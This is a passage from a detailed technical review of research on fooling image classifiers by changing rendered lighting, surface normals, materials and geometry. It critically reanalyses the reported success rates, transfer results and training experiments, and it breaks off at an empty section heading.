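$$\frac{\partial q_u}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial q_v}{\partial u}.$$

A normal map that meets this condition is integrable, meaning that adding up the slopes along any path between two points gives the same difference in height. If the condition fails, the calculated difference depends on the path.

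The attack did not require neighbouring normals to be consistent with a real surface. For example, if four pixels form a square on a flat surface and the normal of the bottom left one is tilted 4 degrees to the side, going right and then up leads to a point 0.07 pixel widths higher than going up and then right, since the tangent of 4 degrees is 0.07. Both routes end at the same pixel, which cannot have two heights, so the surrounding normals would also have to change for the surface to be possible.

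A normal map can fail the condition without being absurd. Quéau and colleagues note that in practice a normal map is never exactly integrable, so methods for recovering shape look for the surface whose slopes come closest to the given ones. The same methods can directly test an adversarial normal map by fitting the closest surface, rendering it under the original light and checking whether the classifier still gets it wrong.

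In *MeshAdv* (2019), Xiao, Yang and colleagues criticised the attack on normal maps because it fixes the camera in advance and may produce implausible shapes. They instead moved the corners of the triangles in a 3D model, so each result was a real surface with matching normals. Their attack was also targeted. They tried to get objects from each of seven classes classified as each of the other six, and succeeded on at least 98.6% of renderings even for the hardest target class.

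So impossible surfaces are probably not the main reason attacks on normals succeed. Both methods control thousands of small regions almost independently, much as a pixel attack does. The comparison is not exact because Xiao and colleagues penalized uneven movements of the corners but set no fixed limit on how much the picture could change. Moving corners can also shift an object's outline, which a normal map cannot do.

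The average changes in the picture support this explanation. Attacks on ResNet-34 through normals needed a typical change of 1.4 levels, much closer to the 0.8 for pixel attacks than to the 4.3 for attacks through light. The 88% for normals is therefore best read as the result of a slightly restricted pixel attack. Such an object would also be hard to build. If it is 45 centimetres wide and fills the picture, each pixel covers about a millimetre. A tilt of 4 degrees across one pixel is then a ridge 0.07 millimetres high, which has to line up with a single camera position.

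### Light under a pixel limit

A limit of 18 levels per pixel is loose for pixel noise, where the common bound is 8, but very tight for changes in lighting. At a pixel with a value of 200, the light can fall by only 9% if the file stores brightness directly, or 19% if it uses the standard sRGB curve. A cloud passing in front of the sun dims the light far more than that, and people still recognise objects easily. The attack therefore tested only lighting changes that a person would hardly notice, and excluded almost all of the variation in everyday light.

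The cut-off rarely took effect. In the attacks on ResNet-34, it affected on average 6.3 of the 200,704 pixels in each picture for normals, 1.6 for light and none for material. Zeng and colleagues counted these pixels to rule out that such edits had fooled the network, since a pixel that has been cut back no longer comes from the renderer and amounts to a small pixel attack. The counts also show that most attacks through light ended well before the limit. The main constraints were the small steps, chosen to avoid the cut-off, and the stop after 120 rounds. The probability of the correct class also fell most slowly in the attacks on light and material. Zeng and colleagues say that a more powerful optimizer might find more adversarial scenes.

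There is thus reason to expect a higher rate for realistic changes of light, because the changes were slight, the search was short, and ResNet-34 was unusually sure of the starting pictures. But the rate could also be lower, because the signed step lowers a dark direction in the environment map by as much as a bright one. Unless the program prevents negative values, some of the successful lighting may contain them.

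Zeng and colleagues reported no random-change baseline for light. Researchers estimated error rates over ordinary ranges of light only in 2021 and 2022.

### Changing the material

Material was the weakest of the three inputs. Changing it fooled ResNet-34 on only 8 pictures, and those needed the largest changes, typically 8.1 levels per colour value. The attacker can adjust 108 numbers, but each one changes the whole object. For instance, making a mug glossier moves and sharpens its highlights, but cannot put a highlight wherever the classifier is sensitive.

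The 108 numbers also don't always describe a possible material. The formula for $f$ automatically satisfies one of the two physical requirements, because swapping the light and the camera leaves $\mathbf h$, and therefore $f$, unchanged. But the formula doesn't limit the total reflected energy, and a negative $\kappa$ makes a lobe reflect a negative amount of light. An attack that allowed larger changes would need to rule out both excess energy and negative reflection.

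An attacker who can vary the material from point to point regains the local control that a single BRDF lacks. For example, *R-PGA* (2026), an attack that designs camouflage, describes an object by its albedo, roughness, normals and how metallic it is at each point. It puts the adversarial pattern into the albedo, which in effect paints the object.

### Searching for a scene behind the pixel noise

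Zeng and colleagues also worked in the other direction, first making an ordinary pixel attack and then searching for normals, light and material that would render to the attacked image. If such scenes existed, the pixel noise would correspond to something physical. They tried two optimizers with three step sizes each. On AlexNet, the rendered image kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others the correct label came back. They summarized this in their conference talk by saying that physical changes did not explain the noise in 97% of cases.

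They thought a system might defend itself by fitting a scene to each incoming picture, rendering that scene and classifying the rendering. This would remove noise that no scene can produce, but it would not stop the direct attacks on normals and light, because the renderer itself produces those pictures.

The 97% makes the experiment look like stronger evidence than it is. The distance between the rendering and the attacked picture stayed almost constant during the search, so the optimizer had barely moved towards its goal. Renderings that stay close to the original will naturally get the original label. A normal map with two free numbers per pixel should also be able to reproduce much of the noise, at least where the noise makes pixels lighter or darker without changing their hue. The paper acknowledges that current optimizers may not be strong enough.

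### The Blender version

With Blender, Zeng and colleagues attacked scenes by changing settings that a photographer could change: five numbers for the light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. They used point lights, not an environment map. Hull and colleagues describe the whole work as an attack on point lights, but that is true only of the Blender version. The search used ZOO, which picks some of the parameters at random in each step and estimates their gradients by finite differences. A penalty kept the changes small.

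The attack fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 pictures within 500 steps and ResNet-34 on 6 within 200. Pixel attacks with the same step limits succeeded on 99 pictures for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34. Because the search on ResNet-34 was so much shorter, the success rates of the physical attack do not show which network is more robust.

In one successful attack, Zeng and colleagues got a cap classified as a helmet by rotating it about half a degree, moving it by 0.002 units, shifting its colour values by up to 0.091 and changing the strength and angle of the light, all together. To find out which changes mattered, they tested every combination of these four groups on a few successful cases. In one picture, the effects roughly added up. In another, rotation alone did little, but adding it to the colour change produced a drop of 26%. Different pictures were sensitive to different groups, so no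 fixed share of the successes can be attributed to lighting.

The Blender results still give a rough upper limit on how often an attack that changes only the light could succeed. The full search over all 14 parameters included every such change, so with the same penalty and a perfect optimizer, light alone could not have succeeded more often. The limit is only rough because real optimizers can do better with fewer parameters.

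On CLEVR, the Blender attack succeeded on 22 of 100 targets within 500 steps, compared with 66 for pixel changes. Many of the 22 successes came mainly from recolouring the object the question was about, although the search had no access to the question. Zeng and colleagues inspected the results and judged that the recolouring had not changed the correct answers.

### Disputed derivatives and untested objects

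The following year, Liu, Tao and colleagues built an analytic renderer and criticised the one used in the first set of attacks. They described it as a network trained to approximate the physics of image formation. Such a renderer is biased toward the style of its training images, and its derivatives are inaccurate wherever its training was imperfect. They also said that the earlier attack took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example, while theirs took a few seconds.

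The point about speed is correct, but the one about training does not match the published formulas. In the system of Liu, Ceylan and colleagues, the trained parts estimate a scene from a photograph. The rendering layer is the closed-form sum given above, with hand-derived derivatives, and the attack's gradient passes only through this layer and the classifier. By the usual definition, this layer is also an analytic renderer. Its errors come from omitting effects such as cast shadows, not from poor training.

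The classifiers' training could also bias the results. Both object classifiers learned from renderings in this particular style, with only 125 3D models per class. Light that fools them may have no effect on a classifier trained on millions of photographs, and the reverse is equally possible.

Nobody photographed any of these adversarial scenes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their findings needed testing in the real world, and thought a finely controlled robot could in theory set up the Blender scenes. In an interview at the conference, Xiaohui Zeng said they had worked in simulators because it is very difficult to make such changes to a real object, photograph it and find out whether the attack has worked.

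## An analytic renderer and the parametric norm-ball, 2018 to 2019

Zeng and colleagues had allowed only changes of light that a person would hardly notice, but in 2018 Liu and colleagues allowed visible ones. People recognise objects under very different lights, so a visible change need not stop them from naming the object. Liu and colleagues wrote a fast renderer for matte objects and used it to attack ResNet-101, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. When each lighting coefficient could move by at most 0.1, optimized light fooled the network on 61.0% of the rendered scenes, compared with 9.1% for random light.

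*Adversarial Geometry and Lighting using a Differentiable Renderer* (2018), by Liu, Tao and colleagues, presented its attack on classifiers as the first to use geometry and lighting, although Zeng and colleagues had used illumination in an attack the year before. Liu, Tao and colleagues renamed the paper *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* for ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, and also proposed a new way to measure a classifier's robustness.

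### A limit on the light

Besides calling pixel noise unphysical, Liu and colleagues objected that the pixel norm-ball comes with no account of which attacker would have to respect it. For light, the parametric norm-ball that they proposed instead is

$$\max_{l,m,c}\,\bigl|U_{lmc}-U^{0}_{lmc}\bigr|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $U^0$ is the starting light and $c$ stands for red, green or blue.

A small limit on scene parameters still allows large changes in the image. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the surface with albedo 0.5 from the earlier worked example can change by 33 intensity levels, about four times the 8 levels that the common pixel norm-ball allows. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared their changes with pixel noise that had the same largest pixel change, at 0.12, 0.53 and 0.82 of the full range (about 31, 135 and 209 levels). They judged the changes to scene parameters more realistic at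 every size.

A pixel change of 0.82 does not by itself make a picture unfair, because two images can look alike without being close in a pixel norm, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) note. They also show that two close images can look different. The same problems could arise with a limit on lighting coefficients, which is also a norm, so human viewers would have to confirm that every light within the limit leaves the object recognisable. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

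The limit also depends on the choice of axes. The 33-level figure applies to a surface whose normal lies along the $z$ axis. If the normal points diagonally between all three axes, more coefficients can add to the same change in brightness, and the same surface can change by at least 45 levels. Rotating the coordinate system therefore changes which lights are allowed. Limiting the length of each band's coefficient vector would avoid this, because rotation leaves that length unchanged.

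### From the loss to a new light

The loss has one term for the class the attacker wants to suppress and another for the class the attacker wants to see. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_t$ that of the target, it is

$$J=\log p_y-\log p_t ,$$

and the attack makes $J$ as small as possible. An untargeted attack leaves out the second term.

The targeted and untargeted versions behave differently on a picture the network is sure about. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_k}$. In the targeted version, everything except two scores cancels, so $J=z_y-z_t$, and the slope with respect to these scores is constant. In the untargeted version, the slope with respect to $z_y$ is $1-p_y$, which is 0.14 for a T-shirt recognised with 86% probability and 0.02 for a boot recognised with 98%, so plain gradient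 descent starts slowly on the boot.

To get from the scores to the light, the program first computes $g_j$, the derivative of $J$ with respect to each pixel $j$, and then combines these derivatives with the shading formula. For one colour,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial U_{lm}}=A_l\sum_j g_j\,\rho_j\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n_j),\qquad U_{lm}\leftarrow U_{lm}-\gamma\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial U_{lm}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. The sum is large when the pixel derivatives follow the same broad pattern as one of the harmonics, for example when brightening the left side of the object and darkening the right would both lower $J$. Fine speckle in the $g_j$ averages out. The coefficients of bands 3 and 5, whose weights are zero, never move at all.

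The starting light was Eucalyptus Grove, a record of real light that Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan had also used. Liu and colleagues described it with 147 coefficients, which covered bands 0 to 6 in three colours.

In one of their examples, the top label changed from T-shirt at 86% probability to miniskirt at 28%, with T-shirt second at 21%. In another, it changed from tiger shark at 77% to tench at 81%, and tiger shark fell to 3%. Each counts as one success, though in the first example only 7 percentage points separated the two labels after the change.

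### Optimized light and random light

For the larger tests, Liu and colleagues collected 75 detailed 3D models from two websites that sell them. They varied the background and the field of view and placed the camera in 16 positions around each object. They kept the combinations that ResNet-101 classified correctly and used 10,000 of those pictures. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they did not train the network further on renderings, so its mistakes are better evidence of how classifiers behave in ordinary use.

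With no limit on the light, the attack always succeeded, which means little, since such an attack can also darken the whole scene. The comparison at 0.1 per coefficient is more useful:

| Change within the limit | Optimized | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, 0.1 per coefficient | 61.0% | 9.1% |
| Shape, 0.002 per corner and axis | 95.3% | 17.5% |

The models are scaled to run from −1 to 1, so a corner can move by a thousandth of the object's width along each axis.

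If the random changes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a surface with albedo 0.5 typically changes by about 11 levels, whichever way it faces. Such smooth, modest shifts in shading and tint were enough to change the classifier's answer for one picture in eleven. Some attackers would be satisfied with that rate. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*, a forum post on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, describes the "test-set attack", in which someone keeps submitting natural pictures until the classifier gets one wrong.

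How much the gradient adds is harder to say. Liu and colleagues report that their attack normally needs fewer than ten steps. If the 9.1% comes from a single random light per picture, ten independent tries would fool the network on

$$1-(1-0.091)^{10}\approx 61.5\%$$

of the pictures, provided all pictures were equally easy to flip. They are not. Some probably flip under almost any change and others under almost none, which makes repeated tries less productive, so the true figure for ten random lights lies somewhere between 9.1% and 61.5%. The optimizer may therefore be much better than a random search with the same number of attempts, or only slightly better. Running ten random lights on each picture would have settled it.

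The 10,000 pictures are also not fully independent, because they show at most 75 models. Each model has only 32 views (two fields of view at 16 camera positions) but appears in at least 133 pictures on average. Many pictures therefore show the same object from the same side against a different background, which Liu and colleagues say had little influence on the predictions. If the predictions for all pictures of one model flipped together, the 95% confidence interval for the 61.0% would be about 50% to 72%. The real uncertainty is smaller than that, but well above the one percentage point either way that 10,000 separate objects would give.

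The rate was much higher than the 14% that Zeng and colleagues found for light on ResNet-34. One likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues used a tight pixel limit and tiny steps. Another is that Liu and colleagues did not restrict themselves to the pictures the network classified with the most confidence. The two rates therefore do not show that ResNet-101 is more sensitive to light.

### One light for several views

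To find one light that works from many sides, Liu and colleagues add up the losses for several views and follow the combined gradient:

$$U\leftarrow U-\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{views}}\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial U}.$$

Each view has its own image and pixel derivatives, but all views share the same 147 lighting numbers. In Liu and colleagues' example, the network recognised a boot from three sides with probabilities of 98%, 98% and 100%. Under the optimized light, it classified the three views as a bottle (15%), a cannon (20%) and a sleeping bag (98%).

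To see whether such a light also works from new positions, they took 500 correctly classified views of an object, optimized the light on some of them, and tested it on all 500.

| Views used in the attack | Lighting | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

Light optimized on a single view fooled the network from 147 of the 500 positions. A shape optimized on one view fooled it from only 3, one of which was presumably the view used in the attack. One would expect this difference because the lighting attack can adjust fewer things. That gives it less control over a single picture, but its changes to overall brightness or tint reach every side of the object, while small dents on one side are invisible from the other.

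The results appear to come from a test on one object, since every percentage is a whole number of views out of 500. Liu and colleagues also give no limit on the light for this test, and a light that leaves the object nearly black or strongly coloured would fool the network from every viewpoint.

### The same light against other networks

Liu and colleagues then took 5,000 pictures that fooled ResNet-101 and tested them on four networks that were not used in the attack. For the pictures with changed light, the error rates were 81.2% for AlexNet, 78.6% for SqueezeNet, 65.0% for VGG and 43.5% for DenseNet. The pictures with changed shapes transferred somewhat less well, with error rates between 40.1% and 71.1%.

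These numbers probably overstate how well the attack transfers to other networks. Liu and colleagues chose scenes that ResNet-101 recognised under the starting light, but they report no error rates for the other networks under that light. AlexNet and SqueezeNet misclassify more than 40% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and VGG and DenseNet misclassify roughly a quarter. The networks rank in almost the same order by transfer rate as by general accuracy.

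If AlexNet had already misclassified 43% of the scenes and stayed wrong on all of them, the changed light would have flipped 67% of the rest, not 81.2%. With a starting error of 25%, the figure for DenseNet would fall from 43.5% to about 25%. These starting errors are guesses based on photographs, and renderings could be easier or harder to classify. Even after such a correction, a light found with one network would often fool another.

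### Run time

The attack took less than 10 seconds per picture. Liu and colleagues report that this is 70 times faster than the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which took 12 minutes. They attribute the speed to the renderer, which uses OpenGL, a standard system for real-time graphics, to work out which triangle each pixel shows.

Part of the 70-fold speedup probably comes from a search that takes larger steps. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 120 rounds with tiny steps, while the attack with the faster renderer took ten steps in 10 seconds, or one second per step. If a typical attack by Zeng and colleagues used all 120 rounds, each round took 6 seconds. The faster renderer would then account for a factor of about 6, and the larger steps for the rest.

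Liu and colleagues describe their derivatives as orders of magnitude faster than OpenDR's, and their renderer handled more than 100,000 variables, compared with OpenDR's limit of 3,500. The higher limit helps with attacks on shape, for which they refined each model to more than 10,000 vertices with three coordinates each. An attack on light has only 147 variables, which OpenDR could handle. Because an image lit by several lights is the sum of the images lit by each one, an attack on light could even have obtained exact derivatives from 49 renderings per view in a slower renderer that includes cast shadows and bounced light.

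### Which of these lights could exist

Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics keep the light realistic, because natural light varies smoothly with direction and a short list of coefficients leaves out rapid variation. A later survey, *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), describes the method the same way. But matte surfaces already blur away almost everything above band 2, so cutting the light off after band 6 hardly restricts what the picture can look like. The unrealistic lights that can noticeably change how a matte object looks are in the lowest bands, which the cut-off keeps.

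The optimizer can vary colour freely because red, green and blue have independent coefficients. It can light an object green from the left and purple from the right, which stage lamps could do but the sky could not. It can also change the brightness, even to the point of darkness. When Liu and colleagues generated adversarial light for training a network, they stopped after 30 steps to avoid "too extreme lighting conditions, such as turning the lights off".

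The light can also become negative, because the published update has no step to prevent it. The starting light, Eucalyptus Grove, can be used to estimate how soon this could happen. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan list its band-0 coefficients as 0.38 for red, 0.43 for green and 0.45 for blue. For each color, the combined length of the three band-1 coefficients is between 0.81 and 0.93 times the band-0 coefficient, well below the maximum of 1.73 for real light.

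If Liu and colleagues used these values without rescaling them, a change of 0.1 per coefficient can raise the ratio to at most 1.64, which occurs for red. Every light within their limit, including those behind the 61.0% result, therefore passes this test, although some might fail a stricter one that included the higher bands. With a limit of 0.12, the ratio for red could reach 1.89, which no lamp or sky can produce. The attacks without a limit could therefore have used lights that fail the test. Those attacks produced the 100% success rate and possibly the results on other networks and new views.

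Lowering the red band-0 coefficient by the limit of 0.1 removes about 26% of the average red light, and raising it by 0.1 adds the same amount. Changes of this size are ordinary outdoors, but the freedom to make them separately for each colour and each harmonic is unusual.

The rendered picture also lacks cast shadows and highlights, and a coarse model can look faceted because each triangle has a single normal. Liu, Tao and Jacobson describe the same restriction in Paparazzi, a related renderer for editing shapes. The background is a plain colour or a photograph, and it stays the same while the light on the object changes, so a person might well notice that the light on a boot does not match the street behind it. *Efficient and Differentiable Shadow Computation for Inverse Problems* says that most differentiable renderers of the time either ignored whether something blocked the light or were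 too slow for training deep networks.

As evidence of realism, Liu and colleagues note that a network trained on photographs recognises their renderings, often with high confidence. This argument is partly circular, because they had discarded the renderings the network did not recognise and reported confidence only for the rest. For the examples they show, they also chose cameras and backgrounds by trial and error so that the network was right at the start, and they avoided classes with nearly synonymous names. This selection is sensible for setting up an attack, but it means their rates don't measure how often lighting would cause errors in unselected images.

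### Skylight with three numbers

Liu and colleagues imagined an ideal attacker who could "rearrange the sun and clouds". Their version of the attack for outdoor scenes does roughly this and avoids most of the problems above. The optimizer can change only three numbers: the sun's angle from the vertical, $\theta_s$; its compass direction, $\phi_s$; and the turbidity, $\tau$, which measures how hazy the air is.

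A daylight model that Preetham, Shirley and Smits published in 1999 supplies the sky. Habel and colleagues later fitted spherical harmonics to it, with one polynomial for each coefficient:

$$\tilde U_{lm}(\theta_s,\tau)=\sum_{i=0}^{13}\sum_{j=0}^{7}p_{lm,ij}\,\theta_s^{\,i}\,\tau^{\,j}.$$

This gives the sky with the sun at a fixed compass direction. Turning the sun by $\phi_s$ mixes the coefficients in pairs:

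$$U_{lm}=\tilde U_{lm}\cos(m\phi_s)+\tilde U_{l,-m}\sin(m\phi_s).$$

Both formulas are easy to differentiate, so the attack needs only one more application of the chain rule. For the sun's height,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_s}=\sum_{l,m}\frac{\partial J}{\partial U_{lm}}\,\frac{\partial U_{lm}}{\partial\theta_s},$$

and likewise for the other two numbers. The three colours can no longer vary independently, the sun cannot sink below the horizon, and the light is physically possible apart from small errors in the fit.

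Adversarial examples are harder to find with skylight, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the small number of parameters. In the one example they show, the network's top answer changed from missile, at 49%, to wing, at 33%, with missile still at 16%, so the network was not very sure of its answer even before the attack. They give no success rate for skylight, which leaves this version of the attack with the least evidence, although it is the most realistic.

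With only three parameters, the search does not need a gradient. A grid with steps of 5 degrees in both angles and five levels of haze has 72 × 18 × 5 = 6,480 skies, which a graphics card can render and classify in minutes. This grid would find nearly every sky that fools the network on a given picture, and would give the share of all skies that do so. That share is more relevant to someone deploying a classifier outdoors than the result of a single search.

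### Albedo and materials

Liu and colleagues also work out the derivative with respect to albedo, the colour of the surface, but never use it in an attack because, they say, other researchers had already studied colour attacks thoroughly. In 2017, for example, Anish Athalye and Ilya Sutskever had optimized the colours on 3D objects to fool a classifier from many angles.

Albedo would have been an easy target, because an optimizer can set it separately for each part of the texture. A texture also stays on the object when the light or the camera changes. But changing the albedo requires painting the object, which an attacker who controls only the lamps cannot do.

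The renderer could not model gloss because its shading formula holds only for matte surfaces. Liu and colleagues suggest adding other material models to create "adversarial materials", but leave this for future work.

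## Training on rendered failures and testing on photographs, 2019 to 2020

Liu and colleagues trained networks on images from their lighting attack, then tested them on real photographs. Adding 100 rendered oranges under adversarial light raised accuracy on photographs of oranges from 4.6% to 65.8%. Using random light instead raised it to 40.4%, and it is unclear how much of either gain came from the lighting. Another group later retrained networks on ray-traced images that had fooled them, covering twelve classes, but those errors came from rotating the objects, and changing the light had no effect.

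### Oranges under a projector

Liu and colleagues trained a 16-layer WideResNet classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, including oranges. They compared training on CIFAR-100 alone with training on two enlarged versions, one with 100 added images of oranges rendered under random light and the other with 100 rendered under adversarial light. Each addition enlarged the training set by only 0.2% but the orange class by a fifth, from 500 images to 600.

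The 100 renderings showed 3D models of oranges from ten sides, against plain backgrounds in five shades from black to white. The program updated them on each of the 150 passes through the data, so a network could train on up to 15,000 different images. For random light, the program shifted each lighting coefficient by up to 0.5 in either direction. For adversarial light, it took steps of 0.05 along the gradient until the network in training misclassified the image, up to a limit of 30 steps. Small changes were enough early in training, but once the network had adapted, the search needed drastic changes or failed.

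For the test, Liu and colleagues photographed oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The results are averages over five networks for each training set:

| Training set | Accuracy on 500 photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and oranges under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-100 test pictures, all three versions scored about 77%.

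### Where the 61 points came from

Random light accounted for 35.8 of the 61.2 points gained, or 58%, and optimizing the light added the other 25.4. Even the 35.8 points may have come largely from something other than the variety of the light, because the renderings also showed the network what a single orange looks like against a plain background. Liu and colleagues report no network trained on rendered oranges under fixed light. They also give no accuracy for oranges photographed under plain white light, so the framing and background may have contributed as much as the projected patterns to the first network's failure on the laboratory photographs.

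All 500 photographs show oranges, so a network that labelled every image "orange" would have scored 100%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 77%, which rules out this behaviour on ordinary pictures, but the network may still have labelled any brightly lit round object in a laboratory "orange". CIFAR-100 also includes apples, pears and sweet peppers, and photographs of those under the same projector would have shown whether the network had learned to recognise oranges or just to output "orange" more often.

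The 25.4-point difference is better evidence that optimization helps, because those two training sets differed only in the light. But the random lights were a weak baseline. In the published coefficients for the starting light, the average level of red is 0.38, so a random shift of up to 0.5 in either direction makes it negative about 12% of the time. If Liu and colleagues used these coefficients unscaled, about 22% of their random lights had a negative average in at least one colour, which is physically impossible. Drawing the random lights from real environment maps would have made the comparison fairer.

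The adversarial lights probably differed from the random ones in more than strength. If each step was 0.05 long, the longest search moved the light by at most 1.5. A typical random light moved by about 1.5 in the 27 coefficients that matter most for a matte object, and by 3.5 across all 147.

It is encouraging that the training helped even though the photographs included effects that the renderer leaves out, such as light from a nearby projector on one side and the slight gloss of orange peel. But the experiment used only one kind of fruit in one laboratory, and Liu and colleagues do not report projecting any light that the optimizer had found. Their experiment shows that training on renderings can carry over to photographs, but it leaves open whether a light optimized in a renderer would fool a network when projected onto a real object and photographed.

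### How a ray tracer differentiates edges and shadows

The second group used Redner, a renderer that can handle the shadows, glossy surfaces and bounced light missing from the oranges. *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (Li, Aittala and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A ray tracer averages many randomly chosen light paths for each pixel. Simply differentiating each path and averaging the derivatives gives wrong answers wherever an object has an edge.

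Take a pixel one unit wide with an edge at position $p$. The colour is $a$ to the left of the edge and $b$ to the right, so the pixel's average colour and its derivative are

$$I(p)=a\,p+b\,(1-p),\qquad \frac{dI}{dp}=a-b .$$

The ray tracer picks random points in the pixel and looks up the colour at each. A tiny movement of the edge leaves every point on the same side as before, so each point's colour has a derivative of zero, and so does the average. The true derivative is $a-b$, but it comes entirely from the change at the edge, where a random point almost never lands.

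Li and colleagues therefore split the derivative in two. Let $\alpha(x,y)$ be positive on one side of an edge and negative on the other, and let $\theta$ be a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For a colour function $f$ on the positive side,

$$\nabla\!\iint \theta(\alpha)\,f\,dx\,dy=\iint \theta(\alpha)\,\nabla f\,dx\,dy+\int_{\alpha=0}\frac{\nabla\alpha}{\|\nabla_{x,y}\alpha\|}\,f\,d\sigma .$$

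Here $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the scene parameters, $\nabla_{x,y}$ the derivative with respect to position in the picture, and $\sigma$ the length along the edge. The first integral covers smooth changes such as shading, and ordinary random sampling estimates it well. To estimate the second, the program picks random points on the edge and takes the difference between the colours on either side, which is $a-b$ in the example.

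Soft shadows work the same way, seen from the shaded surface. The brightness of a point on a table is an integral over the part of the lamp visible from there. A book in between hides part of the lamp, and if the book moves, the visible part grows or shrinks along the book's edge. A scene may contain millions of edges, most of which affect no shadow, so the program sorts them into a tree to skip large groups. The method requires lamps with some area and surfaces that are not perfect mirrors.

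Edge sampling is necessary when a lamp or an object moves, but not when an attacker only dims or recolours fixed lamps, because the shadows then stay where they are. Li and colleagues use a flat plate sliding sideways under a fixed nearby lamp to show how approximate renderers go wrong. Only the pixels at the plate's border should change, but OpenDR (the 2014 renderer) also computes changes in the middle, because it treats the lamp's bright spot as part of the plate.

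Computing the derivatives takes about 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the picture. Estimating them with finite differences takes a hundred to a thousand times as many samples for the same accuracy. A later method, *Unbiased Warped-Area Sampling for Differentiable Rendering* (2020), turns the edge integral into an area integral, so the program no longer has to find edges. *UNDREAM* (2025) notes that the differentiable renderers Mitsuba and PyTorch3D lack complex weather effects, and that many researchers use non-differentiable simulators for these instead.

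Li and colleagues also tried an attack on VGG-16, adjusting 2,256 parameters of a scene with a stop sign, including its shape, the camera, the sun's position and the intensity of the light. VGG-16 at first classified the image as a street sign with 53% probability. After five steps its top prediction was "handrail", at 27%, with "street sign" at 20%. They did not present this as a reliable attack, because computer-generated scenes differ statistically from real photographs.

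### Pixel attacks rewritten for scenes

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, turned such one-off attacks into a general recipe. A semantic counterexample is a scene close to the original one that the network gets wrong. To find one, they take any pixel attack and apply it to the scene parameters instead of the pixels, with the renderer supplying the extra derivatives. They rewrote three attacks:

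- The iterative fast gradient sign method works much as it did for Zeng and colleagues.
- Projected gradient descent, in their version, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after the inventors of the pixel version, looks for a small change $\pi$ to the scene parameters that still causes an error:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \|\pi\|+c\,\max\Big(z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k,\ 0\Big).$$

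Here $z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ in the changed scene, and $y$ is the correct class. The second term is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Once that lead is gone, the objective depends only on the size of the change.

Different scene parameters need different step sizes. A rotation of 0.15 radians is modest, but moving the corners of a 3D model by 0.15 would wreck its shape. Jain and colleagues chose the step sizes by having three people inspect the results.

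Jain and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on objects from ShapeNet, the library that Zeng and colleagues had also used. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet photographs, and Jain and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on 12,843 renderings in twelve classes. The attacks could change the viewing angle and the positions of the object's vertices. For comparison, they also sampled five rotations per picture and kept the most damaging one. They sampled either at random or by Halton sampling, which spreads the rotations evenly over the range.

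| Change to the scene | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Random, up to 17 degrees | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Random, up to 43 degrees | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, up to 17 degrees | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Halton, up to 43 degrees | 27.4% | 38.3% |

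Halton sampling over the wide range did more damage than any gradient attack on either network. Jain and colleagues object that sampling is inefficient because it takes five renderings to get one useful picture, but their attacks also ran for five steps, each of which needs a rendering and a gradient. The gradient attacks therefore did less damage with the same number of renderings and more computation. Sampling did not have the advantage of a wider range either, since five steps of the gradient sign method could turn an object by up to 43 degrees for VGG-16, the same as the wide random range, and by up to 129 degrees for ResNet-50.

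People recognized the objects in the changed scenes much better than the classifiers did. Jain and colleagues showed 15 of these scenes to each of 30 people, who named the object correctly 98% of the time and rated the realism of the changes at 6.35 out of 10 on average.

### Rotation, not light

Rotation caused most of the errors. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, changing only the viewing angle cut VGG-16's accuracy to 54.3%, while changing only the corner positions left it at 89.2%. The results also depended on the object. All three gradient attacks reduced accuracy from 97% to zero for buses but left it at 84% or higher for airplanes.

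Jain and colleagues also used Redner to change the light. They report in an appendix that this did not affect accuracy, and they leave it out of their tables. They do not say how far the light could move, so their result does not contradict the 61% that Liu and colleagues had measured on ResNet-101. There are also reasons to expect a lower rate here. With only twelve classes, most of them very different from each other, a network has fewer chances to confuse an object with a similar one, as when new light changed a classifier's label from T-shirt to miniskirt. The network's last layer had also been trained on renderings in the same style.

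A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues attacked SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in street pictures, using a system that breaks a picture into objects and redraws it. On a synthetic driving dataset, changing only the weather and time of day lowered average precision, a common measure of detection accuracy, from 99.4 to 98.8. Moving, turning and reshaping the cars at the same time lowered it to 65.9.

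### Retraining and transfer

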